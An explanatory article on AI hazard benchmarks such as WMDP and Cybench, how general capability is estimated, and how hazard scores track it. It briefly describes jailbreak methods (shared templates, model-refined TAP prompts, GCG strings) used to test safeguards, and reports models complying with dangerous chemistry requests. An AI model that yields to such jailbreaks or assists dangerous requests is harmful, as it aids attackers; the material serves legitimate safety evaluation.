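# Separating hazard-specific signal from general capability in AI hazard benchmarks

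## Why a rising hazard score is ambiguous

A hazard benchmark is meant to test whether an AI model has knowledge or skills that could help cause serious harm, for example in biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. AI companies and government institutes run these benchmarks on large language models, and a high score can lead a developer to add safeguards or hold a model back.

Newer models score higher on most hazard benchmarks, but they also score higher on tests of mathematics, law, programming and general science. General capability is what a model's scores on many different benchmarks have in common. Researchers estimate it as one number per model, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI fits to dozens of benchmarks. When a new model beats its predecessor by ten points on a biology hazard test, it may have improved in dangerous biology specifically, or it may have improved at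 everything. The hazard-specific signal is the repeatable part of a hazard score that general capability does not account for.

### Two hazard benchmarks and two general ones

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 4,157 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Publishing questions on how to build a weapon would itself be hazardous, so the academics and consultants who wrote the benchmark asked about the precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge. They started from threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take, and removed any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. The cybersecurity questions, for instance, range from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after a break-in.

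Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. They don't take a high score alone as proof that a model is dangerous, because the model may still be unable to put that knowledge together in the right order.

Capture-the-flag tasks measure something closer to performance. In these contests, teams of security professionals or students exploit a weakness in a program or server to retrieve a secret string, the "flag". *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions, in six categories that include cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The model works as an agent, typing commands into a Linux machine, reading the output and trying again. It scores 1 if it finds the flag and 0 otherwise. In one task, the files reveal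 a username and password, and a programming error lets the agent bypass the one-time code.

Cybench also rates each task's difficulty by how long the fastest team in the original competition took to solve it, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The models of 2024 solved whole tasks without help only when that time was 11 minutes or less. Later models have passed that limit, but because tasks that took humans longer also tended to be harder for the agents, solving times made the results easier to interpret than a percentage alone.

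Two general benchmarks serve as a comparison for these. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. GPQA is harder and narrower. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it has 448 four-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the field got 65% right, while skilled people from outside it got 34% after spending more than half an hour on average with unrestricted web access. Guessing would give 25%.

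General-capability and hazard benchmarks overlap. MMLU includes virology and computer security, and GPQA has biology and chemistry questions throughout. WMDP uses the same four-choice format as both. Cybench is useful for comparison because it covers cybersecurity, one of WMDP's three subjects, but does not use the four-choice format.

### Four explanations of the same rise

Suppose a developer's new model scores 80% on the biology part of WMDP, where the old one scored 65%. The simplest explanation is that the whole gain comes from general capability. On this explanation, the new model was trained on more text of every kind and is better at interpreting questions and ruling out wrong answers. Its scores in law and physics should then have risen too, and someone could have predicted the 80% from those scores alone.

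General capability may also have risen while the model gained something hazard-specific on top, perhaps because the developer trained it on many virology papers to serve medical customers. In that case, the general scores would have predicted, say, 73%, and the other seven points are particular to the subject. Of the four explanations, only this one includes hazard-specific signal in the rise.

A model's score may also rise because it handles the test's format better. Hendrycks and colleagues compared GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), with UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model that its makers had trained further on question-answering datasets. UnifiedQA scored 48.9% on MMLU and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of format, but it does show that something other than size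 can raise a score on a test of broad knowledge. Getting better at four-choice questions would raise a model's scores on WMDP, MMLU and GPQA together, and the resulting correlation would look like general capability. Scores on agent tests can also depend on the software through which the model acts. When Zhang and colleagues gave models a fuller terminal or a web search, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better and OpenAI's GPT-4o did worse.

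Last, the developer may have trained the model on the test or on very similar material, possibly by accident, since public questions end up in training data. Freiesleben (2026) points out in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that a test may then measure memorised answers instead of skill. Zhang and colleagues tried to limit this by choosing recent competitions, with nearly half of their tasks released after December 2023, when the training data of all but one of their models ended. This protection weakens as later models train on more recent text.

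Training aimed at the test raises the hazard score above what general capability predicts, just as a real gain in dangerous knowledge would. Subtracting the predicted score therefore doesn't isolate hazard-specific signal, because the two causes can't be distinguished from a single score. Subtraction can also hide a real hazard-specific gain if a developer has tuned its model to MMLU, which makes the estimate of general capability too high. All four causes can act at once on one model.

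### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Psychologists faced this difficulty long before language models existed. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) calls for two kinds of evidence that a test measures what it is meant to measure. Convergent evidence is agreement between independent ways of measuring the same thing. Discriminant evidence is a sufficiently weak relation to measures of other things. The paper's summary states that "Tests can be invalidated by too high correlations" with tests from which they were supposed to differ, which is also relevant to hazard benchmarks.

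Campbell and Fiske's standard example is a test of social intelligence from the George Washington University series, which R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936 alongside a test of mental alertness. They compared the memory, comprehension and vocabulary parts of each test. If social intelligence were a separate ability, its three parts should have correlated more strongly with one another than with the parts of the other test. They correlated with one another at only 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31, while social vocabulary correlated with ordinary vocabulary at 0.47 and social comprehension with ordinary comprehension at 0.48. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data gave no support to social intelligence as a separate dimension.

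Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that every test combines content with a method, so people's scores vary partly because of how they are tested. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that they reanalysed, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with the same classmates' ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Sharing a method produced a much higher correlation than sharing a trait. Researchers can detect this effect only by measuring more than one trait with more than one method, which is why Cybench and WMDP are more informative together than either is alone.

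Li and colleagues' best evidence for WMDP as a proxy is that two models scored about as well on 122 biosecurity questions withheld as too sensitive to publish as they did on the public ones. This is weak convergent evidence, because the same team wrote both sets in the same four-choice format. Campbell and Fiske treat agreement between very similar methods as reliability, meaning that repeating the measurement would give the same result, and reserve validity for agreement between very different methods. The result gives good reason to think that the public questions stand in for more dangerous questions, but much less reason to think that they stand in for dangerous acts.

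A test that fails the discriminant check, which compares it with measures of something else, may be a case of the jangle fallacy, in which two measures seem to differ because their names differ. The opposite mistake, the jingle fallacy, is taking two measures to be the same because they share a name. Kelley (1927) discussed both in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements*, and Blötner (2025) still defines them the same way in *Extending Lawson and Robins’ (2021) guideline*. "Grit", or perseverance towards long-term goals, may be a recent example of jangle. *A Conceptual Framework to Integrate Research Programs on Self-Regulation in Education* notes that older measures, such as conscientiousness, capture most of what grit could explain in school achievement.

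"Biosecurity knowledge" could be a jangle, a new label for what MMLU already measures. "Cyber capability" could be the opposite, a jingle, because researchers use the phrase for both answering four-choice questions about attack tools and breaking into a server. A single column headed "cyber" encourages this error. *Beyond redundancy*, an article on the spread of overlapping concepts in psychology, argues that jingle errors get less attention because standard statistical tools are better at finding redundancy.

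In the discriminant check, a low correlation with general capability can come from a bad benchmark, since a test full of errors will correlate weakly with everything. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which correlated many AI safety benchmarks with general capability, takes a high correlation as a sign that a benchmark measures capability, but cautions that a low one does not show that the benchmark is good.

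### Two questions that come apart

Much confusion about hazard scores comes from treating two questions as one. The first is whether the model can do the hazardous task. The second is whether we learn more from the hazard test than we would from a general capability index. The answers can be very different, as a harmless example shows.

A firm wants a model to keep its books. Arithmetic and accounting are both among the subjects in MMLU, so let arithmetic stand in for a general index. These scores are invented:

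| Model | Arithmetic | Accounting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 |
| B | 55 | 35 |
| C | 70 | 50 |
| D | 85 | 65 |
| E | 95 | 75 |

The accounting score is always the arithmetic score minus 20, so the two are perfectly correlated. Once the firm knows the arithmetic scores, the accounting test adds no information to the comparison between models. But if the firm needs a score of 70 in accounting, only model E qualifies, and nobody could have known that from the arithmetic scores alone. Someone had to give the accounting test to some of the models to learn that the difference was 20 points.

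The rule can also fail. If a sixth developer trains its model on millions of ledgers, the model might score 70 in arithmetic and 90 in accounting. Its arithmetic score would predict an accounting score of 50, well below the firm's requirement, even though it is the best of the six at accounting. Only the accounting test, which was redundant for the first five models, would show this.

Kelley made a related point about schools in 1927. He wrote that whether a test of basic sums is adequate depends on its purpose. It is inadequate for measuring arithmetic ability as a whole, unless speed and problem-solving are so highly correlated with basic sums that they need no separate measurement. On this view, correlation can reduce the testing needed without changing what pupils can do.

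If a cyber benchmark ranks models exactly as a general index does, a model at the top of both can still break into servers, and its general capability may be what makes it dangerous. Ren and colleagues observe that more capable systems could do more harm in malicious hands. Conversely, a chemistry test might consistently rank models differently from the general index because of a quirk in its wording, yet have little to do with making a weapon.

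### What depends on the answer

Evaluators have limited time and money. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to develop, and a capture-the-flag suite needs working servers and a tested solution for every task. If an existing index closely predicts a hazard score, evaluators have little reason to run the hazard test on every model just to rank them. They would do more good by spending the money on tasks closer to real harm and keeping the cheaper test to flag models whose scores depart from the prediction.

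A close relation between hazard scores and a general capability index would also tempt developers and regulators to apply stricter safeguards to any model above a certain value of the index. A high correlation is not enough for this, because hazard tests must first establish the value at which the dangerous ability appears, and the relation must then hold for the next model. It will hold least well for a model that a developer has deliberately specialised.

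Experiments have also tested whether a developer can remove one hazard without weakening the whole model. Li and colleagues tried unlearning, which is further training that aims to delete a body of knowledge. Their method pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous texts towards that of a novice, while keeping its activity on ordinary Wikipedia text close to the original. In Zephyr-7B, a small open model, accuracy on the biology part of WMDP fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. In the larger Yi-34B, the biology score fell from 76.3% to 30.9% and MMLU from 72.9% to 69.0%. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes a newer method that, compared with an earlier technique, left two small models with lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores.

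So a strong correlation between hazard scores and general scores across many models does not prove that the two are inseparable inside one model. Scores can rise together because developers give each new model more of everything. An index built from general benchmarks would have barely moved after the change in Zephyr-7B, and would have given a badly wrong estimate of its remaining hazardous knowledge.

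But the separation was not clean. The same treatment largely preserved scores in college biology and college computer science but sharply lowered them in MMLU's virology and computer security subjects, which cover legitimate knowledge close to what it was meant to remove. Li and colleagues did not try the treatment on chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general capability. All these results come from small models answering multiple-choice questions. An agent that finds a flaw in a server uses much the same skill as a programmer who repairs one, so removing the first ability without the second is likely to be harder than removing facts about viruses.

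## How general capability is estimated

To tell whether a hazard score rose by more than general capability predicts, researchers need a number for general capability. No test measures it directly, so they infer it from models' scores on many benchmarks. Most use one of two methods. Principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data, gives each model one weighted sum of its scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead fits a curve that links each model's capability to each benchmark's difficulty.

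### Principal component analysis

The researcher starts with a table of scores, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Scores vary more on some benchmarks than on others, so the researcher standardises each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Each score is now the number of standard deviations a model is above or below the benchmark's average, which makes scores comparable across benchmarks.

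Next, a computer finds the weights, one per benchmark, that make the weighted sum of a model's standardised scores vary most between models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise scaling up the weights would always increase the variation. This weighted sum is the first principal component, and a model's value on it is its general capability score. The computer finds the second component in the same way, except that it must be uncorrelated with the first. The "capabilities score" of Ren and colleagues is the first component of a set of general benchmarks.

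When all the benchmarks rise and fall together, the first component captures most of the variation between models. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at the same level r, its share of the variation is:

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

The first principal component's share of the variance in standardized scores is hard to interpret without knowing the number of benchmarks. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.5, the share is 60% with five benchmarks and 51% with forty. Even five uncorrelated benchmarks give a share of 20%.

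*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied the method to five benchmarks: MMLU, a subset of GPQA, two mathematics tests and a programming test. Across the 19 models with complete scores, the first component explained 90% of the variation. Its weights were all between 0.44 and 0.46, and five equal weights would each be 0.447, so the general score is almost the plain average of the standardised scores. On a scale from 0 for the weakest model, Llama 2 70B Chat, to 100 for the strongest, OpenAI's o1-preview, GPT-4 scores 58.

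Even a table of random numbers has a first component, so researchers use parallel analysis to check whether a component is larger than chance would produce. They shuffle each column separately, which removes any real relationship between the benchmarks, then recompute the components, and repeat this many times. They keep a component only if it is larger than 95% of the corresponding components from the shuffled tables. In units where each benchmark contributes 1, Krakauer's first component was 4.50, above the threshold of 2.06. His second was 0.35, below the threshold of 1.48, so he kept only the first.

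The check matters most for small tables. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) analyzes 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks and two measures of capability. The first component captured 48.7% of the variation. When the researchers replaced the scores with ranks, the share fell to 40.8% and parallel analysis retained no component. They declined to infer any underlying safety factor.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

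Principal component analysis needs a complete table, and real tables are full of gaps. Developers stop running old benchmarks once models score near 100%, and nobody goes back to run a new benchmark on every old model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, designed the method behind the ECI to work with such gaps. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

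predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The predicted score is 50% when they are equal, and the slope a determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.97 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high setting. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, their predicted scores would be 48% and 88%.

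The common scale lets the method compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect them. In this invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 1 and the easy one has a difficulty of 0:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not run (prediction: 12%) | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| New | not run (prediction: 95%) | 73% | 3 |

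The middle model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 2. It scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must also be 2. The new model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is one unit higher, at 3. The old and new models are therefore three units apart, although they have no benchmark in common.

Nobody knows the slopes in advance, so each benchmark needs several models in common with the others. Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. Their program starts every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values.

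The data don't determine the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Only differences between ECI values are meaningful. GPT-5 mini at its medium setting has an ECI of 142, and in Epoch AI's data it scored 78% on a competition mathematics test and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems.

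Each estimate has a margin of error. Epoch AI gives o1 an ECI of 142.7, with a 90% confidence interval from 140.9 to 143.7, and o3 an ECI of 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. These two intervals do not overlap, but the interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has an ECI of 144.6, overlaps both. Subtracting the general part from a hazard score carries this error into the result.

The fitted curves account for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Because the curves were fitted to these same scores, the percentages measure how well one number summarises known results, not how well it forecasts new ones.

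The method has weaknesses that matter for hazard tests. Its curve runs from 0% to 100%, but guessing alone scores about 25% on a four-choice test such as WMDP. The method uses average scores instead of answers to individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high, because most models still score near zero on them. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune models to popular benchmarks and that a specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

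### How much one dimension explains

Several groups have measured how much of the variation in benchmark scores a single dimension captures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) uses scores for 156 models from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind the ECI. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reviews two earlier results, one by Ruan and colleagues and one by Ilić and Gignac.

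| Source | Year | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 2024 | chat models | general benchmarks | principal components | 70.8% |
| Ren and colleagues | 2024 | base models | general benchmarks | principal components | 78.3% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 2024 | 77 | 7 | principal components | about 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 2024 | 591 | 12 | factor analysis | 65.6% |
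| Epoch AI | 2025 | those with at least 8 scores | those created since 2023 | principal components | about 50% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 2026 | 156 | 10 | factor analysis | 75% |
| Krakauer | 2026 | 19 | 5 | principal components | 90% |

These shares measure slightly different things, so the spread from 50% to 90% is a smaller disagreement than it looks. The choice of benchmarks alone can produce most of the spread. When Krakauer dropped GPQA and kept four benchmarks, 22 models had complete scores and the first component captured 93%. When he used six, only nine models had complete scores and the first component captured about 62%, calculated from the size he reports for it. In his data, the programming test had almost no correlation (0.04) with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Epoch AI's set is more varied than any of Krakauer's, with tests of video understanding, computer use and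 a factory-building game, and scores on more varied tests will have less in common.

The range of models tested also affects how much the first component explains. Krakauer's 19 models run from Llama 2 70B Chat, released in July 2023, to reasoning models such as o1-preview. When some models are much better than others at everything, all the benchmarks rank them alike and the first component explains more of the variance. In Ren and colleagues' results, it explains less among chat models than among base models, possibly because each developer tunes its chat models in its own way, while base models have had no further training to turn them into assistants.

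Krakauer handled missing scores by discarding every model without a full set, which left him with a small sample of widely tested models. Epoch AI kept models with at least eight scores and filled each gap using the five most similar models. Filling gaps this way tends to make the table look more orderly than it is, so Epoch AI's share of about half may, if anything, be high for that set of benchmarks. But some of its scores come from outside sources that tested models under different conditions, which adds noise and lowers the share.

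Principal component analysis summarizes all the variation in the table, including measurement error and variation specific to single benchmarks. Factor analysis gives each benchmark its own error term and models only the variation that benchmarks share. On the same table, the leading factor will account for no more of the total variation than the first principal component. Haznitrama and colleagues' 75% comes from factor analysis, so principal component analysis would probably have given a slightly higher figure.

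### The second dimension and Claude's profile

In Epoch AI's analysis, the second component was only borderline significant by parallel analysis, and the rest looked like noise. The second component gave positive weights to tests of long tasks and computer use, and negative weights to tests of video understanding, visual physics and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The post calls it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Claude models and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

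Ho and colleagues found the same pattern with a different method. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its capability predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for multimodal tasks.

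Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. The indices compare language models with each other, so they don't measure how hard the tasks are for people.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that, on these indices, Claude models score above their general ECI in software and below it in mathematics. The software advantage has lasted through most generations of Claude. The mathematics gap may be narrowing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within one point of their general ECI. Part of the contrast arises because the general index includes the software benchmarks, so strong software scores raise a model's general ECI and make its mathematics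 look weaker by comparison. A real difference in training is still the most likely source of such a persistent pattern.

A fuller solution would give each model several capabilities. The ECI formula would then replace a(C − D) with a sum such as a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ − D, where each benchmark has a separate slope for each capability. Ho and colleagues suggest this as future work. However, scores alone don't determine how to define the capabilities. An analyst could describe every model by its software and mathematics capabilities, or by their sum and difference, and with suitable slopes both descriptions would give the same predicted scores. Extra assumptions can select one description, for example that a new release in a model family is probably better than the last one. The definitions then depend partly on those assumptions, especially when most of the score table is empty.

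The same freedom explains how Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors where others found one. They ran factor analysis on 60 models and 44 tasks and gave the factors names such as "Domain QA" and "Grad-level reasoning". GPQA and a trivia test fell under different factors, though both are question-answering tests. But they required enough factors to account for 85% of the variation and assumed from the start that the skills were uncorrelated. Rotating the axes to make them easier to interpret also divides a large general factor among them. Maimon and colleagues say that eight is not the uniquely correct number. Their result is good evidence that models have different profiles, but much weaker evidence against a general factor.

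### Two readings of the dominant dimension

If one dimension dominates, researchers still have to explain why. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would look alike. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is increase that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each need their own work, but developers improve them together because customers want them all.

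Correlations between benchmarks can't show whether models have a single general ability or many independent abilities that improve together. If several developers each divided their budgets evenly among ten independent abilities, they would rank in order of budget on all ten. Every pair of benchmarks would correlate strongly, and one component would capture nearly all the variance, just as if there were a single ability. Psychologists have argued about the same ambiguity in human intelligence tests for more than a century. Krakauer accepts that language models show this statistical regularity but distinguishes it from the claim that a single capacity causes it.

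There is historical evidence for both readings. When developers began training large language models on ordinary web text, the models beat specialised systems on many language tasks, as the deep reading would predict. AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else, which fits the contingent reading, but it was a very different kind of system and so reveals little about language models. Epoch AI's analyst takes the Claudiness component as a small piece of evidence for the contingent reading, because Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though he notes that such training might still generalise well to other tasks.

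He proposes finding an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for and checking whether it correlates with the general dimension. This test is hard to run because outsiders don't know what developers put in the training data. Haznitrama and colleagues came fairly close to running it. They adapted three psychological tests for language models: visual pattern puzzles, a search for hidden tokens, and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, which supports the deep reading. But the picture version of the pattern puzzles correlated at only 0.09. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the low figure may reflect how badly many models handle images.

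Changing one ability and checking whether others change gives stronger evidence about whether they are separate. The unlearning experiment on WMDP did this, and its success in a small model suggests that the abilities are separate, at least where a test depends on knowing facts.

Kearns suggests that the single dimension may instead reflect model size, measured by the number of parameters, since larger models do better on most tasks. He objects to principal component analysis because it has no error term, so the quirks of a particular test end up in the capability estimate. He also objects to ordinary factor models because they leave out size. His own model combines the two approaches. Size influences several underlying capabilities, which influence benchmark scores through an S-shaped curve, with separate errors for each test.

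He fitted the statistical model to the scores of 4,395 openly available language models, from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. It fitted better than a standard factor model, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fit more accurately than a method based on principal components.

This doesn't make general capability an illusion. If size improves a model at everything, size is one cause of general capability, and a score that tracks it can still predict other scores. Size may also be a weaker explanation than Kearns suggests, since he reports that it accounted for only 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. Outsiders also can't apply his method to the most capable commercial models, because their developers rarely publish parameter counts.

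If the deep reading is right, a general index should keep predicting hazard benchmark scores even for models with unusual training, but if the contingent reading is right, it will predict them only as long as developers improve hazard-related skills at the same pace as other skills.

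## How closely hazard scores follow general capability

In 2024, Ren and colleagues measured how closely WMDP scores follow general capability. The models they tested are now old, but this still appears to be the most direct published measurement.

### The 2024 correlations

Ren and colleagues tested 26 openly available chat models from eight developers, from a Qwen 1.5 model with half a billion parameters to Falcon 180B. Their general capability score was the first principal component of the models' results on 12 benchmarks, including MMLU and tests of common sense, logic, medicine, mathematics and school science. They then used Spearman's correlation to compare how the models ranked on this score and on WMDP.

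Spearman's correlation depends only on the order of the models. Rank the models from best to worst on each of two measures, and let d be the gap between a model's two ranks. With n models and no ties, the correlation is:

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

If five models rank in the same order on both measures, their rank correlation is 100%. If two adjacent models swap places on one measure, the squared rank differences sum to 2 and the correlation falls to 90%. The correlation doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores, so a high value doesn't mean that WMDP scores are predictable to within a point or two.

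They repeated the comparison with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For models without a published figure, they estimated it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. This gave them estimates for 21 of the 26 chat models. They also ran the capability comparison on 27 base models.

| Benchmark | Capability, chat models | Compute, chat models | Capability, base models |
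|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | −87.5% | −91.1% | −92.5% |
| WMDP chemistry | −81.1% | −83.0% | −90.8% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | −86.0% | −85.7% | −88.4% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% | −79.2% |
| Jailbreaks written by a model (TAP) | −42.8% | −22.5% | −78.7% |
| Jailbreaks found by gradient search (GCG) | −28.4% | −9.2% | −61.5% |
| GPQA | 77.7% | 77.2% | 80.4% |
| QuALITY (reading long passages) | 88.8% | 91.6% | 90.5% |

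The WMDP figures are negative because Ren and colleagues inverted WMDP accuracy so that a higher score on every safety benchmark would mean a safer model. With ordinary accuracy, the three correlations would be +87.5%, +81.1% and +86.0%, because more capable models answered more questions correctly.

Scores on two multiple-choice tests may correlate partly because both reward skill at multiple choice. Training compute has no test format, yet the compute column shows that WMDP scores follow it just as closely. Skill at multiple choice could explain this only if larger training runs also improve that skill, which is possible but very unlikely to be the full explanation.

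### Knowing and helping

The jailbreak rows look quite different. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model past its safeguards, and the score here is the share of attacks that fail. Ren and colleagues attacked models with 1,405 templates that people had written and shared, with prompts that another model drafted and refined (TAP), and with strings of characters found by search and added to the request (GCG). All the requests came from HarmBench, a set of 410 that ask for help with illegal or harmful behaviour.

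Among chat models, resistance to jailbreaks was only loosely related to capability, even within one subject. For HarmBench's biological and chemical requests, the three correlations with capability were between −14% and −26%, while those for WMDP's biology and chemistry questions were above 80% in absolute value.

A plausible reason is that WMDP tests what a model knows, whereas a jailbreak benchmark tests whether it will help. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) reports that two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, both scored 70–75% on WMDP-based chemistry, but o1 complied with 10–15% of dangerous requests and GPT-4o with 50%. Ren and colleagues found a similar split in machine ethics. Scores on a test of whether models recognise everyday moral considerations had an 82.2% correlation with capability, while scores for ethical behaviour in text adventure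 games had a correlation of −49.9%. They offer the distinction between knowledge and behaviour only tentatively, and advise researchers to measure each benchmark's correlation with capability instead of guessing it from the label.

Jailbreak scores correlate with general capability much more strongly in base models than in chat models, which supports this reading. Base models have not been trained to refuse, so whether an attack succeeds depends mostly on whether the model can write a competent answer. Developers train chat models to refuse in different ways and to different degrees, which would weaken the correlation.

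A newer result supports the same conclusion. *PropensityBench* (2025) scored how inclined models acting as agents were to take harmful actions in areas such as cybersecurity. Safety on this measure correlated at only about 0.10 with a model's LMArena rating, which is based on people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. However, that rating is a rough measure of general capability. An earlier version of it correlated at only 62.1% with Ren and colleagues' capability score, so the correlation with safety may be weak partly because the rating measures capability imprecisely.

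These low figures for refusal and behaviour don't show that dangerous knowledge is separate from general capability, because they don't measure knowledge. A model may refuse to discuss virology it knows well, and a model without safeguards may have no dangerous knowledge to share.

### Finding a fair yardstick

Ren and colleagues give three reference points for judging whether 87.5% is high. Scores on the mathematics parts of the SAT and ACT, two American university admission tests, correlate at 81.5%. Ren and colleagues' general benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average among chat models, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. The researchers call any correlation below 40% low.

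The first two figures compare one test with another, but the WMDP figures compare one test with a composite of 12. A composite normally correlates more strongly with a benchmark than two benchmarks do with each other, because averaging cancels out many of the quirks of single tests. Comparing the WMDP figures with 67.5% therefore overstates how closely WMDP is tied to general capability.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose that K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, and that a further benchmark, left out of the composite, also correlates with each of them at r. Its correlation with their equally weighted sum is:

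r × √(K / (1 + (K − 1) × r))

With 12 benchmarks and r = 0.675, the simplified formula predicts that a typical general benchmark outside the composite should correlate with it at about 81%, well above r itself. A benchmark inside the composite should correlate slightly more strongly, at about 84%, because it is partly being compared with itself. The actual average for the 12 was 83.0%, so the formula works well here, even though it assumes equal weights and uses ordinary correlations instead of rank correlations.

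Ren and colleagues also tested two real benchmarks of this kind, GPQA and QuALITY, which they left out of the composite. They treated both as benchmarks for "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. GPQA correlated with capability at 77.7% and QuALITY at 88.8%, and the correlations for all three WMDP subjects fall between these values. By the fairer standard, WMDP follows general capability about as closely as an ordinary test of science or reading does.

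The 40% line needs the same adjustment. Under the formula's assumptions, a benchmark that correlates with the composite at 40% would correlate with single general benchmarks at only about 34%. The line is also imprecise because there are only 26 models, so an observed correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value from about 1% to 68%. The equivalent range is about 74% to 94% for WMDP biology and about 62% to 91% for chemistry, so the differences between the three subjects could easily be chance. The true uncertainty is larger because eight of the models are from the Qwen 1.5 family and aren't independent.

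*Safety, or Just Capability?* found almost no correlation (+0.02) between two agent-safety benchmarks across 18 models. A smaller sample of seven models gave a correlation of −0.64, which misleadingly looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety.

A wide range of ability among the models also raises correlations, and this sample ran from a tiny model that could do very little to some of the best open models of its day. Comparing WMDP with GPQA and QuALITY on the same models partly corrects for this, because the wide range raises the correlations for all three benchmarks.

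### Why WMDP passed one test and failed another

Ren and colleagues conclude that WMDP is not prone to "safetywashing", their word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. The inverted WMDP score's correlations with capability are above 80% in magnitude, but they are negative. A developer that trains a larger model will therefore usually see this score get worse, so it can't use the score to advertise the larger model as safer. To improve the score, it has to suppress the hazardous knowledge, for example by unlearning.

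This conclusion is sound, but it only concerns incentives. The inverted score is also flawed for comparing models, because a model too weak to answer anything looks very safe. It works best for comparing one model before and after a treatment, as Li and colleagues did with Zephyr-7B.

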